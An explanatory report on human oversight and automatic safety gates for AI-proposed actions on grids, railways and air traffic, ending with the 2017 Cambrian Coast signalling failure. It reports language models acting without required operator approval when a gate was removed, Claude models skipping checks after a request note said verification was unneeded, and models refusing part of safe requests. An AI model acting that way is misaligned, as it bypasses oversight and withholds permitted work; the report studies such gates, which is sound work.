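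### AI4REALNET: one project for three networks

The EU research project AI4REALNET studies how people and AI can share decisions on power grids, railways and air traffic. The Swiss railway SBB, the French grid operator RTE and TenneT take part. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) argues that decisions in the three fields have much in common, especially those in rail and air traffic. Operators in all three choose from a very large number of possible actions, often in real time and with conflicting goals.

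*Periodic Reporting for period 2*, a report on CORDIS, the EU's research information site, describes the project's three levels of control. At the first level, people are fully in control. At the second, called co-learning, people and AI make decisions together and learn from each other. The third is full AI-based control, though according to the project description on CORDIS, even autonomous systems rely on human supervision.

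Three open simulators provide the test networks: Grid2Op for power grids, Flatland for railways and BlueSky for air traffic. *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (2026) explains that Flatland divides time into steps and the railway into cells, and tracks which train occupies which cell. Operators see the AI's recommendations through an interface called InteractiveAI. A presentation by AI4REALNET (2026) also lists an alarm function among the components. Leyli-abadi and colleagues cite an earlier design for grids in which the AI warns the operator in advance when its confidence in its next actions is low, so that the operator has time to understand the situation before having to take over.

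AI4REALNET has defined 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios, with protocols for measuring workload, trust and user experience. It also has programs that simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures. The CORDIS report, which covers work up to September 2025, describes these methods but gives no results from tests with professional operators. TenneT's user study of GridOptions did involve professionals, but they never saw a poor plan. AI4REALNET could test how operators respond to poor advice if some of its simulated failures corrupted the AI's advice and researchers counted how often operators accepted it.

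### How often people follow wrong advice

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, counted this with psychology students in a simplified ship navigation task. Each student steered a ship on a screen while another ship approached. After 16 seconds a decision aid usually recommended a left or right turn, and the student had 8 seconds to choose. The students knew that the aid made mistakes but not how many.

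| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 72 | 56 |
| Wrong turn recommendations | 4 of 32 | 8 of 32 |
| Wrong advice followed | 68% | 57% |
| Correct turn advice followed | 72% | 75% |

In the first experiment, the students behaved almost the same way whether the advice was right or wrong. The second group did better, but still followed more than half of the wrong advice and rejected a quarter of the correct advice.

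The aid in the first experiment got 28 of its 32 turns right. A student who followed 72% of those and rejected 32% of the four wrong ones would have chosen the better turn about 21 times, or 67%, compared with 87.5% for the aid alone. The same calculation for the second experiment also gives 67%, against 75% for the aid. The students would have done better by accepting all the aid's advice, because they rejected more correct turns than wrong ones.

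These results don't show that a control room should accept all AI advice. The participants were students, not navigators, and a single false acceptance in air traffic can be far worse than many false rejections. In the experiments, "wrong" advice meant the turn with the worse combined score for safety, efficiency and right-of-way rules, which was not always the more dangerous turn. In the second experiment, students who followed wrong advice kept the ships further apart than those who rejected it.

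The students in the second experiment followed the aid less often on hard problems (64%) than on easy ones (81%). Pharmer and colleagues attribute this to a loss of trust, since the aid made more mistakes on hard problems. All students had the same 8 seconds, so the results don't show the effect of giving them more time.

False rejection was also the more common error in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the West Point military academy. The public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. The 9.0% is 143 cases out of 1,592, a total that seems to include trials with correct advice, so it is not comparable with the students' 68%. The difference between the public and the cadets is more informative, and suggests that background or training matters.

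*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to hurry. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts worked on a task from their own job, so the students' 68% is a poor estimate for working controllers.

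Experts can also follow wrong AI advice. In an older medical study, *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, 23 health professionals used an AI tool to help decide whether to admit or discharge patients, a familiar kind of decision for them. When the tool was right, almost 90% on average made the correct decision. The tool gave wrong advice in two cases, and 15 of the 23 followed it in one case and 11 in the other.

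*Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (Borghini, Latrach and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to a real control room. Twenty professional air traffic controllers at ENAC, the French civil aviation school, handled dense simulated traffic for 24 minutes, and the analysis covers 17 of them. For the first eight minutes they had extra tools, including a program that slightly changed the speed of conflicting aircraft and marked them with a clock symbol. They then worked for eight minutes without the tools, and finally with faulty versions, in which the program marked some aircraft as taken care of when it had done nothing to resolve the conflict.

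This is a harder test than a bad recommendation because nobody asks the controller to approve anything, and the symbol suggests that nothing is left to do. Psychologists call failing to notice such a problem an error of omission, and following wrong advice an error of commission. *What is Human in Judgment?* measured only errors of commission.

Borghini and colleagues wanted to relate brain activity to performance. They calculated each controller's performance score by dividing an expert's rating by the controller's own rating, then dividing the result by the time the controller took to answer a pop-up question. The score does not show how many unresolved conflicts the controllers missed, and it is an odd measure of safety because controllers can raise it by rating their own work lower.

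Research on grid operators has been even slower. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) developed a way to measure trust, workload and the quality of operators' decisions when a neural network recommends actions, and tried it in a pilot with one participant.

### Whether explanations solve the problem

Many developers hope people will catch wrong advice if the AI shows its reasons, and some experiments support this. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants chose uncrewed vehicles for missions with the help of a program that was right 75% of the time. They made more accurate decisions when they could see how the program had calculated its advice. Showing them how confident the program was did not help.

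Confidence figures didn't help the students in the ship experiment either. Those who saw the figures followed 61% of the wrong advice and the others 51%, a difference that could easily be chance. This may be partly because the figures ranged only from 65% to 80%, while the aid's real accuracy ranged from 59% on hard problems to 100% on easy ones, so students could hardly have learned from them when to be careful. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) found that people who saw an AI's confidence were more likely to follow its wrong advice when that confidence was too high, and less likely when it was realistic.

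An explanation also has to show some visible sign of the error. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* describes how this worked in a similar vehicle task. If the program had overlooked a factor, the symbol for that factor was missing from the display, and if it had miscalculated, the displayed score was wrong. An attentive participant could find either mistake. A mistyped line rating in the network model would not be visible in this way. The explanation would show correct arithmetic and make a wrong decision look well founded.

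An older experiment on supervising small drones, *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), had a similar result. When the drones made a wrong decision and explained it, online participants answered 23% of questions about the situation correctly, compared with 62.5% when the decision was right. Five domain experts also accepted the drones' mistaken action and believed there was a person in the scene. The study concluded that explanations made automation bias worse. Professionals in the medical study also relied on wrong advice, whether or not the tool explained it.

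The MAHALO project tested explanations on professional controllers, but did not include deliberately wrong advice. At the lowest level of explanation, controllers saw only a line showing the advised heading. The next level added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict, and the highest added text giving the distance the system aimed to keep between the aircraft. Westin and colleagues expected more explanation to raise acceptance, but it had no clear overall effect, and if anything controllers responded less favourably.

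The likely reason is that controllers differ in how much distance they like to keep. Once the explanation showed them the system's target, those with similar habits tended to agree and the others tended to change the advice. Westin and colleagues conclude that an explanation should help people make an informed decision, which may well be to refuse the advice. But a controller who refuses advice because they would have done it differently is checking for familiarity, so unsafe advice that looks familiar could still get through.

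Explanations also take time to read. Controllers watching Falcon liked being able to see its complete plans, but one said "it is a lot to interpret". The developers of another air traffic agent made a tool for replaying its decisions step by step. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) recommends the tool for training and validation but warns that so much detail would burden controllers in routine work. Explanations are probably most useful before the agent goes into service, when instructors can look for repeated mistakes without also having to handle traffic.

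### What approval needs in order to work

Poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call this an illusion of control. They argue that an overseer has to understand when to intervene and be able to do so, and that oversight should be judged by whether it makes harm rarer or less severe. Having an approval button doesn't show that oversight meets these standards, even where the law requires human oversight.

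To judge the AI's advice, a person first needs information that does not come from the AI. An air traffic controller can see the radar display and hear the pilots, and a rail signaller may know that a platform is crowded or a switch is unreliable. But the same faulty radar track can mislead both the AI and the controller.

The time available limits how many recommendations a person can check. If a dispatcher needs two minutes to check each one and pass it on, they can handle ten within a 20-minute horizon, and any more will go through unchecked or not at all. Earlier advice gives people more time to check. ASTRA, which researchers tested with controllers and traffic flow managers, forecasts complex traffic up to an hour ahead and proposes changes of height, speed or route, according to *Real-time validation of an AI-based solution for tactical air traffic complexity prediction*. But earlier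 forecasts are more likely to be wrong, so somebody has to check again before the aircraft arrive.

Authority means being able to refuse the advice and do something else. The Italian controllers in MAHALO could modify the advice but could not choose to move the other aircraft, so they did not control that part of the decision. Refusing must also not be too burdensome, because a dispatcher who has to justify every rejection but not acceptances will probably accept more advice.

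Practice is the easiest condition to take for granted, because today's controllers have so much of it. MAHALO's participants in Italy had an average of 21 years of experience, and those in Sweden had 16, all of it gained by solving conflicts themselves. CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems* reports that they were reluctant to accept solutions without inspecting them first. Controllers who have spent their careers approving an AI's solutions might be less demanding and less able to think of better ones.

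Controllers also need practice with wrong advice, which may be rare in daily work. A company could mix known errors into simulator sessions and count how many its staff accept. If they catch all 30 errors in a test, their miss rate is probably below 10%, because a team that missed 10% would catch all 30 only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). Showing a miss rate below 5% would take about 60 errors without a miss. Most of the advice in the test should be correct, both to measure false rejections and because people who expect errors look harder than they do on an ordinary shift. The result would apply only to the kinds of error in the test.

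## Automatic tests of AI-proposed commands on simulated grids

An automatic gate can check every command in a fraction of a second, and it is no less reliable during a quiet shift. Researchers have tested several gates on simulated grids. Most of these gates accept or reject a command based on its effect in a network model. They stop nearly all unsafe commands when the model matches the grid, but perform much worse when a record in the model is wrong, which is common on real grids.

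### The release rule in TwinGridShield

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a gate for language models that send commands to a grid. The model can only propose changing a generator's output, opening a line, disconnecting some of the load, or doing nothing. It has no direct access to the equipment, so every proposal has to go through the gate.

The gate begins with the form of the command. It checks that the line or generator exists, that the numbers are in the allowed range and that no field is missing. This catches typing errors but little else, since a perfectly well-formed command can still cut off part of the network. The gate therefore applies the command to a copy of the current grid state and runs a DC load flow, the approximation that GridOptions uses for its large search. The predicted state has to meet these conditions:

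- The network stays in one piece and the calculation has a solution.
- No line carries more than its rating.
- Every generator stays within its limits.
- The disconnected load stays within a fixed budget, both in total and at critical sites.

Rafy writes the release rule as a product of two tests:

*G*(*x*, *a*) = **1**[*a* is well formed] · **1**[*f*(*x*, *a*) is in *S*]

Here *x* is the current state of the grid, *a* is the proposed command, *f* is the network model's prediction, and *S* is the set of states that meet the conditions. Each bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 if false, so *G* is 1 only when the command passes both tests. If *G* is 0, nothing changes on the grid, and the gate sends a list of the violated conditions to a human operator or a separately certified controller.

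Rafy proves that no released command can lead to a state outside *S* under three assumptions: every command goes through the gate, the equipment carries out only released commands, and the network model exactly predicts the quantities that *S* limits. The proof takes only a few lines because the result follows almost directly from the assumption of an exact model. Engineers can keep commands from bypassing the gate by restricting access to the equipment, but they cannot make a network model exact.

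The test grid was the IEEE 14-bus system, a small standard network with 14 nodes, five generators and 20 lines. A random program made the proposals instead of a language model. In 500 of the 1,000 trials, it chose an unsafe command with a probability of 84%, to imitate a manipulated AI system, and made 421 unsafe proposals. A check of form alone let all 421 through, and a filter that searched the input for suspicious phrases let 210 through. The gate with the network model blocked all of them and refused no safe command. It took less than half a millisecond in 95% of cases.

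Rafy decided which commands were unsafe using the same network model, ratings and conditions as the automatic test, so only a programming error could have produced a false acceptance. Rafy acknowledges this and treats the zero false acceptances as evidence that the software follows its own rule.

### Ratings that are too high

In the more useful experiment, the gate's model differed from the simulated grid. In one version, the actual load at each node differed from the measured load by a random amount up to a set limit. In the other, every line's actual capacity was lower than its rating in the model.

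| Size of the error | Unsafe commands accepted, wrong loads | Unsafe commands accepted, wrong ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

A rating that is too high lets a command overload the real line, as in the earlier example of the mistyped rating. Errors in load measurements do less damage because some are too high and others too low, so they partly cancel out, whereas the ratings in the test were all wrong in the same direction.

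The gate rejected no safe commands in either version. For the ratings, this is inevitable, because if every real line can carry less than the model allows, any command that is safe on the real grid is also safe in the model. An operator who watched only for false rejections would therefore see nothing wrong.

On a real grid, only some ratings are wrong, and some of those are too low, so 30% is a pessimistic figure. But wrong ratings have long been a problem, as several cases without any AI show. A transmission line or transformer circuit can carry only as much as its weakest component, so an inventory that omits a component can give too high a rating. According to White & Case's *American Electric Power Service Corporation (AEP), FERC Docket No. NP18-6*, the company's ratings database omitted two sections of tubing, which made the ratings of three transformers too high. The error lasted two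 years, during which two of the transformers exceeded their correct emergency ratings 3.6% and 2.2% of the time.

Braun and Huey (2026), in *Facility Ratings Internal Controls*, give an example of how such an error arises: somebody enters three switches in the database as a single item rated at 2,000 amperes, although two of them are rated at only 1,200. Braun and Huey work for Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in Texas, and their presentation still lists wrong ratings among the major risks to the North American grid. Company mergers and repairs after storms are other common causes, according to NERC's *ERO Enterprise Themes and Best Practices for Sustaining Accurate Facility Ratings* (2022).

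The ground under a line can also differ from the drawings. NERC's *Consideration of Actual Field Conditions in Determination of Facility Ratings* (2010) describes a line owner that surveyed its network with lasers after an outage and found more than 100 places where the wire was too close to the ground. A wire sags as it heats up, so the owner had to change the ratings of many of these lines.

Certrec's *Orange and Rockland Utilities, Inc. (ORU) Assessed a Penalty of $102,000* reports that the utility had to lower incorrect ratings by 1% to 34%, with three quarters of the reductions below 11%. A gate that used only 89% of each listed rating would have covered most of these errors, but it would also have given up 11% of the capacity of every correctly rated line. Ruling out every false acceptance in Rafy's worst case would have required giving up 20%.

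NERC recommends that a qualified person walk through the substation, photograph the nameplates and compare them with the database. This person should be independent of whoever maintains the ratings. A company that checks a fifth of its sites each year takes five years to check them all. That is slow, but a correct rating improves every later decision by the gate, whereas a margin reduces usable capacity every day.

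### When refusing is not enough

A gate that can only refuse commands also depends on receiving good ones. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) tested a gate on programs that had learned by trial and error to run a 14-bus grid in the Grid2Op simulator. The gate simulates each proposed action one step ahead and replaces it with doing nothing if any line would exceed 98% of its rating.

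Malik then took a line out of service and let the programs run the grid for up to 200 steps. Without the gate, a simple program lasted 50 steps on average, and the highest line loading averaged 121%. With the gate, it lasted 158 steps, with about 24 refusals per run. The highest loading still averaged 114%, well above the 98% limit, probably because doing nothing doesn't relieve a line that is already overloaded or about to be. A different program, which chose among broader strategies, completed all 200 steps with a highest loading of 85% and was refused only once every four runs.

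The better proposer therefore achieved more than the gate did. Malik's descriptions of the gate and the programs vary within the paper, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The gate also used the simulator as its network model, which removed the errors that mattered most in Rafy's test. It simulates only one step ahead, so it can miss an overload that builds up slowly.

Another kind of gate enforces fixed rules without predicting a command's effect. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes one for a language model that helps operators of a simulated Greek transmission grid. The language model may call only listed tools and take a limited number of steps. An operator has to approve any action with consequences outside the analysis, and every number in an answer has to come from the engineering software.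 These rules held in all 1,416 runs with four language models. When the researchers removed the gate, the same language model carried out the action without permission in all 45 runs that required approval.

Rafy's proof assumes that no command bypasses the gate, and the 45 runs are good evidence that software has to enforce this. But the rules of Mylonas and colleagues only cover permission. The operator still decides whether an action is safe, using figures from the same network model.

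### Wrong records on a local grid

Records tend to be worse on distribution grids, the local networks that supply homes and businesses. Many local lines have three live wires, called phases, and a house or small solar installation usually connects to only one. The utility records which one. Blakely (2024), in *Data Considerations for ML in Distribution System Model Calibration*, attributes inaccurate models to maintenance, storm repairs and old systems.

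Blakely, Reno and Feng (2019), in *Spectral Clustering for Customer Phase Identification Using AMI Voltage Time Series*, estimated how many phase records were wrong. Customers on the same phase see similar rises and falls in voltage, so a program can group them by their smart meter readings and compare the groups with the records. The study covered three feeders, the lines that carry power from a substation into a neighbourhood, and estimated that about 9%, 16% and 18% of their customers had wrong records. The lowest figure was for the feeder where the utility had spent the most time correcting errors. The researchers checked some of the results on Google Street View, where the wire connection is visible.

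In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) tested how such errors affect a gate by simulating two versions of a 123-bus feeder with 26 solar installations. One version represents the real grid, and the other is the operator's network model, including any errors in the records. The gate uses only the operator's model and the measurements, and the "real" version then shows whether its decision was safe. This avoids the circularity of the matched 14-bus test.

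An operator has limited the output of several solar installations to protect the local grid, and each request is for a group of two to five of them to export more power. Extra export raises the voltage nearby, which must not exceed the nominal value by more than 5%. For a 240-volt supply, the limit is 252 volts.

The ordinary gate checks the measurements for contradictions, calculates the voltages after the change and approves the request if no voltage is above the limit. The proposer uses the same state estimate and records as the gate. If a record is wrong, the proposer may request too large a change and the gate may approve it because of the same error. This is the shared fault *c* in the earlier two-gate calculation. The signallers' display in the Cambrian Coast failure of 2017, which involved no AI, had a similar weakness.

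With correct records, the ordinary gate worked well. It approved 3% of the unsafe requests, none of which exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%, and refused 3% of the safe ones.

### A meter reading and a trial step

Xia's independent check runs after the ordinary gate approves a request. The gate picks the four points where the network model predicts the largest voltage rise and reads the smart meters there. It then adds the predicted rise to each reading, and every sum must stay within the limit. The readings replace the state estimate, so an error in the estimated voltage no longer matters, but the calculation still relies on the predicted rise.

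To test that prediction, the gate lets the installations make half or a quarter of the requested change. It then reads the meters again and compares the measured rise with the predicted one. Any constant meter error cancels out in this comparison. If the two rises differ too much, the gate blocks the full request and refers it to an operator.

If the state estimate for a house is 246.0 volts and the network model predicts a rise of 5.0 volts, the ordinary gate calculates 251.0 volts and approves the request.

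Suppose the estimate is wrong because of a voltage regulator, a transformer that adjusts the feeder's voltage in small steps. The records show its tap, or position, one step too low. A typical step is 0.625%, or 1.5 volts, so the house is really at 247.5 volts. The smart meter shows this, and the sum is now

247.5 + 5.0 = 252.5 volts

The gate refuses the request without a trial step.

Now suppose the regulator's record is correct, but the line's impedance (its opposition to alternating current) is 60% higher than recorded. The meter reads 246.5 volts, so the predicted rise of 5.0 volts would bring the house to 251.5 volts, which is within the limit. But the full request would actually raise the voltage by 8.0 volts, to 254.5 volts. The gate first applies half the request, with a predicted rise of 2.5 volts. The measured rise is 4.0 volts, which brings the house to only 250.5 volts. In Xia's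 simulation, meter noise and model error ordinarily cause a difference of about 0.4 volts between the predicted and measured rises. The difference here is 1.5 volts, almost four times as large, so the gate rejects the request.

A quarter step would have given a gap of 0.75 volts, about twice the random variation. A gate that refused requests on such weak evidence would also stop many safe ones. Yet the gate has to use this less informative step when the voltage is already near the limit, where an error would matter most, because half the request might itself be unsafe.

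Wrong phase records are harder to catch because the smart meters' phase labels come from the same records, so the gate may check for the largest rise on the wrong wire. In 27% of the unsafe approvals that remained, none of the four meters was at a point that would exceed the limit. More often, at least one meter was at such a point, but the trial step was too small to reveal the error.

### What the check caught and what it cost

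The table shows how many unsafe requests each gate approved when the records contained different errors. The last row shows how many safe requests each gate refused when all the records were correct. The gate with a margin works like the ordinary gate but lowers the voltage limit by 0.5% of the nominal voltage.

| Error in the records | Ordinary gate | With meter readings | With readings and trial step | With a 0.5% margin |
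|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar unit on the wrong phase | 42% | 28% | 12% | 13% |
| Line impedance too low | 24% | 12% | 10% | 0% |
| Inverter setting wrong | 12% | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Regulator tap one step too low | 14% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| *Safe requests refused, records correct* | 3% | 21% | 22% | 51% |

In the inverter error, a function that counteracts high voltage is off but the records show it as on, so the voltage rises further than the model predicts.

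The gate's performance depends heavily on how it uses the meter readings. When it only checked whether they disagreed with the state estimate, it still approved 40% of the unsafe requests with a wrong phase and 24% of those with a wrong impedance. Adding the predicted rise to the reading worked better because the sum predicts whether the voltage will stay below 252 volts.

Separate meters make little difference for accidental errors. When the gate used fresh voltage readings from the solar installations, it approved 29% of the unsafe requests with a wrong phase, compared with 28% when it used smart meters. Separate meters matter much more when somebody deliberately falsifies data. In that case, the ordinary gate approved 95% of the unsafe requests, and the full independent check approved 3%.

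The ordinary gate's test for contradictory measurements caught some errors because they were so large. When the records showed the wrong position for a switch or the wrong status for a capacitor bank, a device that raises the voltage, the gate blocked every unsafe request. But it also blocked all the safe requests with the switch error and 57% of them with the capacitor error, and would keep doing so until somebody corrected the record.

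The independent check refuses so many safe requests mainly because the meters are inaccurate. Their typical error in the simulation is about 0.3%, or 0.76 volts. Suppose a safe request would bring the house to 251.5 volts, half a volt below the limit. One meter will read more than half a volt too high about 25% of the time. If all four meters are equally close to the limit and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one reads over the limit is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. Usually some of the meters are further from the limit, which lowers this chance. Using meter readings alone, the gate refused 56% of the safe requests that would end within 0.25% of the limit, but only 1% of those that would end between 0.75% and 1% below it.

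Adding meters raised the share of safe requests that the full check refused, from 11% with one meter to 37% with 16. When Xia lowered the meters' constant error from 0.5% to 0.1%, refusals by the gate that used only meter readings fell from 36% to 9%.

That remedy does not work for a margin. A 0.5% margin lowers the limit from 252 to 250.8 volts, and a 1% margin lowers it to 249.6. Xia chose safe requests that would bring the highest voltage to between 249.6 and 251.9 volts. Nearly half of that range is above 250.8 volts, and practically all of it is above 249.6. As this would suggest, the test refused 51% of the safe requests with the 0.5% margin and all of them with the 1% margin.

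Still, the smaller margin let fewer unsafe requests through than the independent check for every error in the table except a wrong phase, where the two were about equal. A utility that worried only about accidental errors and rarely received requests near the limit could reasonably choose the margin because it is simple and needs no extra meter readings. On a feeder where solar owners regularly want to export up to the limit, the margin would waste much more power.

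### From the test feeder to a real one

Xia placed the requests near the limit because those are the hardest to judge, and made about half of them unsafe. The percentages are therefore not forecasts for an ordinary day. Suppose a utility receives 1,000 requests a year, of which 40 are unsafe, and four of those 40 involve a solar installation on the wrong phase. At Xia's rates, the ordinary gate would approve about 1.7 of the four and the independent check about 0.5. The true numbers could be lower, because requests that go far over the limit are easier to catch.

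The drawback is also smaller far from the limit, where the meter check refuses almost nothing. Xia suggests using the check only when the network model predicts a small margin. This would also save time, because reading smart meters on demand takes minutes. But a wrong record can make the predicted margin too large, so the margin below which the check is used should be set generously high.

The simulation covers one feeder at single moments in time, and cloud cover doesn't change between the two meter readings. On a real feeder it could, and the gate might then report an error in the network model when only the weather had changed, or miss a real error that the cloud masked. All the requests near the limit also came from one part of the feeder, behind the same regulator.

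Xia and Rafy both calculate steady flows and voltages. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* that such calculations cannot show whether a grid will remain stable after a disturbance. A transmission operator would need additional tests before letting such a gate approve switching actions.

### Claude models as proposers

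Xia also gave the decision to three Anthropic language models: Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. They were not told that a gate existed. Each model could run the state estimate, predict the effect of a change, read up to 12 smart meters and carry out one trial step. It then approved the request in full or in part, refused it or referred it to a person.

The AI models checked the meters on their own in 89% to 100% of the runs without a gate. A simple script that relied on the network model caused violations in 13 of the 23 unsafe requests with a wrong phase record, compared with 4 for Haiku, 1 for Sonnet and none for Opus.

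Xia then added rules for the independent check to the prompt. Violations changed to 1 for Haiku, 4 for Sonnet and 2 for Opus, changes that could easily be due to chance. A script that followed the same rules exactly caused 6 violations. Rules short enough for a prompt are cruder than the statistical tests in the gate, so even following them perfectly would not have prevented every violation. Meng and colleagues likewise warn that physical requirements in a prompt cannot replace numerical checks.

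The models could also skip the check. When requests included a note that verification was not required, Haiku approved two unsafe requests in full without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading 12 meters, none of them at the point where the network model predicted the largest rise. Xia applied the independent gate to the models' decisions. The gate stopped every violation that the note had caused and reduced the violations with wrong phase records from five to one across the three models.

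The models were cautious even when requests were safe and the records were correct. In those cases they released only 68% to 76% of the power that the solar owners had asked for, mostly because they approved only part of a request. The trusting script, with the independent gate behind it, released 96%. A model that routinely approves three quarters of a safe request will cause few violations, but the owners lose a quarter of the extra output they could have sold.

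In a further trial, Haiku and Sonnet could use the independent checker as a tool, and it issued a digital token when it accepted their proposed settings. The simulated grid carried out whatever the model submitted in the voluntary version, but only settings with a matching token in the compulsory version. Xia ran two scripts for comparison, one that submitted only settings the checker had accepted and one that never called the checker.

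| Proposer | Violations, voluntary | Violations, compulsory | Power released, voluntary | Power released, compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 9 of 50 | 11 of 50 | 77% | 72% |
| Sonnet | 10 of 50 | 13 of 50 | 81% | 79% |
| Script that always obeys the checker | 10 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 77% | 77% |
| Script that never calls the checker | 18 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 97% | 0% |

The violations in the table are for unsafe requests with wrong phase records. Making the checker compulsory did not help the language models because they already used it nearly every time. Haiku used it in 93% of the voluntary runs and Sonnet in all of them. The small increases in violations could be due to chance. Nearly all the violations came from settings that the checker had accepted, and the models did about as well as the script that simply obeyed it.

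The size of the trial step explains many of the misses. Of the settings that the checker accepted after a quarter step, 44 of 135 were unsafe, compared with 1 of 119 after a half step. The gap is partly because the gate uses quarter steps in the riskier cases, but such a small step also provides little evidence for judging a setting.

The models caused more violations when they had the checker as a tool (about one in five) than when Xia applied the gate to their decisions afterwards (1 in 69). The two trials used different cases, which may explain some of the difference. But in the earlier trial, the models had already made their own meter checks and trial steps, and had cut back many requests before the gate was applied. With the checker as a tool, they had no trial step of their own and could submit whatever it accepted, so the gate was closer to being the only safeguard.

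A compulsory check still makes sense because it adds little overhead when the AI is careful and stops an AI that skips verification. Xia suggests reducing the remaining violations by using a larger trial step where the voltage allows it, or by taking a second meter reading. Correcting the phase records would address the cause.

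## The Cambrian Coast signalling failure of 2017

In October 2017, an automatic restart on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales wiped seven speed limits from the computer that sends them to trains, but the signallers' screen went on showing all seven as active. AI played no part in the failure. One software fault both kept the limits from the trains and hid the fact that they were missing. The limits themselves were correct, unlike in the grid simulations, where a wrong record could mislead both the proposer and the gate.

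### How a speed limit reaches a train

In 2011 Network Rail, which owns the line, replaced its lineside signals with a pilot version of the European Rail Traffic Management System. Each train now receives a movement authority by radio. This gives the train permission to run over a particular piece of track and sets its maximum speed. A screen in the cab shows the driver this speed, and onboard equipment enforces it. If the movement authority omits a temporary limit, the screen doesn't show it and the equipment doesn't enforce it. The driver won't see the limit beside the track, because the line has no trackside signs for temporary limits.

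RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), the final report of Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, traces the data from the control centre in Machynlleth:

1. A signaller enters the location and speed at a terminal called GEST.
2. The GEST server stores the limit and sends it to the radio block centre, the computer that issues movement authorities.
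3. The radio block centre includes the limit in the authorities it sends to trains.
4. It also reports the limits it holds back to the server, which compares them with the signaller's entries and sends the result to the terminal. A green flag means that the limit is in force, and a red flag means that something went wrong.

The radio block centre kept permanent speed limits through a restart but lost temporary ones, which it stored in volatile memory. The GEST server therefore had to send the temporary limits again after every restart.

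Railway engineers grade safety functions by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4. The radio block centre had to meet level 4, which allows one dangerous random failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. GEST was designed only for level 2. To make up the difference, its supplier, Ansaldo STS (now part of Hitachi), added a human check. After a restart, signallers had to compare the limits on the screen with a printed list, then click an icon to let trains run again. The software was supposed to enable the icon only if its own comparison found no discrepancy, so an automatic check had to pass before a human could give approval.

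### The restart and the morning after

Just after 11 p.m. on 19 October, equipment on a train at Machynlleth requested track that the radio block centre had given to another train. The centre restarted itself, as its programmers intended, because a controlled restart is safer than an unpredictable response to a conflict. Such restarts happened 10 to 12 times a year. The signallers followed their usual procedure, and normal service resumed at about 11:19 p.m. The centre no longer held any of the seven temporary speed limits, but all their flags were green.

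Trains started running again at 7:17 the next morning, and the first three drivers reported nothing unusual. At about 10:02 the fourth train passed through a 30 km/h limit near Barmouth at about 80 km/h. Its driver then reported a fault with the speed information in the cab.

The limit had been in place since 2014 to give people at a level crossing enough time to see an approaching train. A train first visible from 200 metres away, for example, would reach them in 24 seconds at 30 km/h but in only 9 seconds at 80 km/h. Nobody was hurt. According to RAIB's interim report, *Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line* (2018), many of the other missing limits were in places where stations or permanent limits already kept trains slow.

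Drivers were supposed to read about temporary limits in a weekly notice and report any that were missing from the display. The safety design did not rely on this check, but it was the only one that worked, and just one driver in four made a report. RAIB suggests that staff may trust the display more than their memory of the notice.

A technician restarted the radio block centre several times without success, then called Ansaldo. The technician deleted the GEST database on the advice of an Ansaldo engineer, and staff re-entered the speed limits by hand. A test train ran slowly over the line while its driver confirmed that each limit appeared. Normal service resumed at 3:50 p.m., but the recovery had destroyed the database and event log that could have proved the cause.

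### Why the screen stayed green

The GEST server's program consisted of several threads, parts that run side by side. One thread communicated with the signallers' terminal and another with the radio block centre. A third, the Operation thread, passed data between them and compared the limits. The two communication threads sent a message every half second. An alarm went off if either connection failed, but nothing monitored the Operation thread.

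Ansaldo built a replica of the system in France, where its engineers reproduced the Machynlleth failure by stopping the Operation thread. Both connections stayed up, so there was no alarm. The radio block centre received no temporary limits and operated as if there were none. The terminal kept showing the limits from before the restart. Because the server normally updated it only when something changed, a signaller could not tell from the lack of updates that the server had stopped working.

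RAIB considers a corrupted database the most likely reason the thread stopped. The database stored each limit twice, once with its position in kilometres and once with its distance from a radio beacon on the track. Both entries had the same identifier, such as TSR01. If an error changed one identifier to TSR07, the server would find no matching pair when it next started from that database, and the Operation thread would stop. The programmers had not included effective protection against corrupted data.

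The fault could have been present for days or weeks before the restart. Until the restart, the radio block centre still held the correct limits and sent them to trains. An attempt to change a limit would have produced an error message, but nobody needed to change one. The limits had reloaded correctly after an earlier restart on 27 September, so any corruption must have occurred after that.

There were two small signs of trouble. An "unknown exception" message would have appeared briefly on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally works. The flags would also have all come back green at once with the thread stopped, whereas after a normal restart they turn green one by one as the server confirms each limit. The signallers' instructions did not tell them to watch for this difference.

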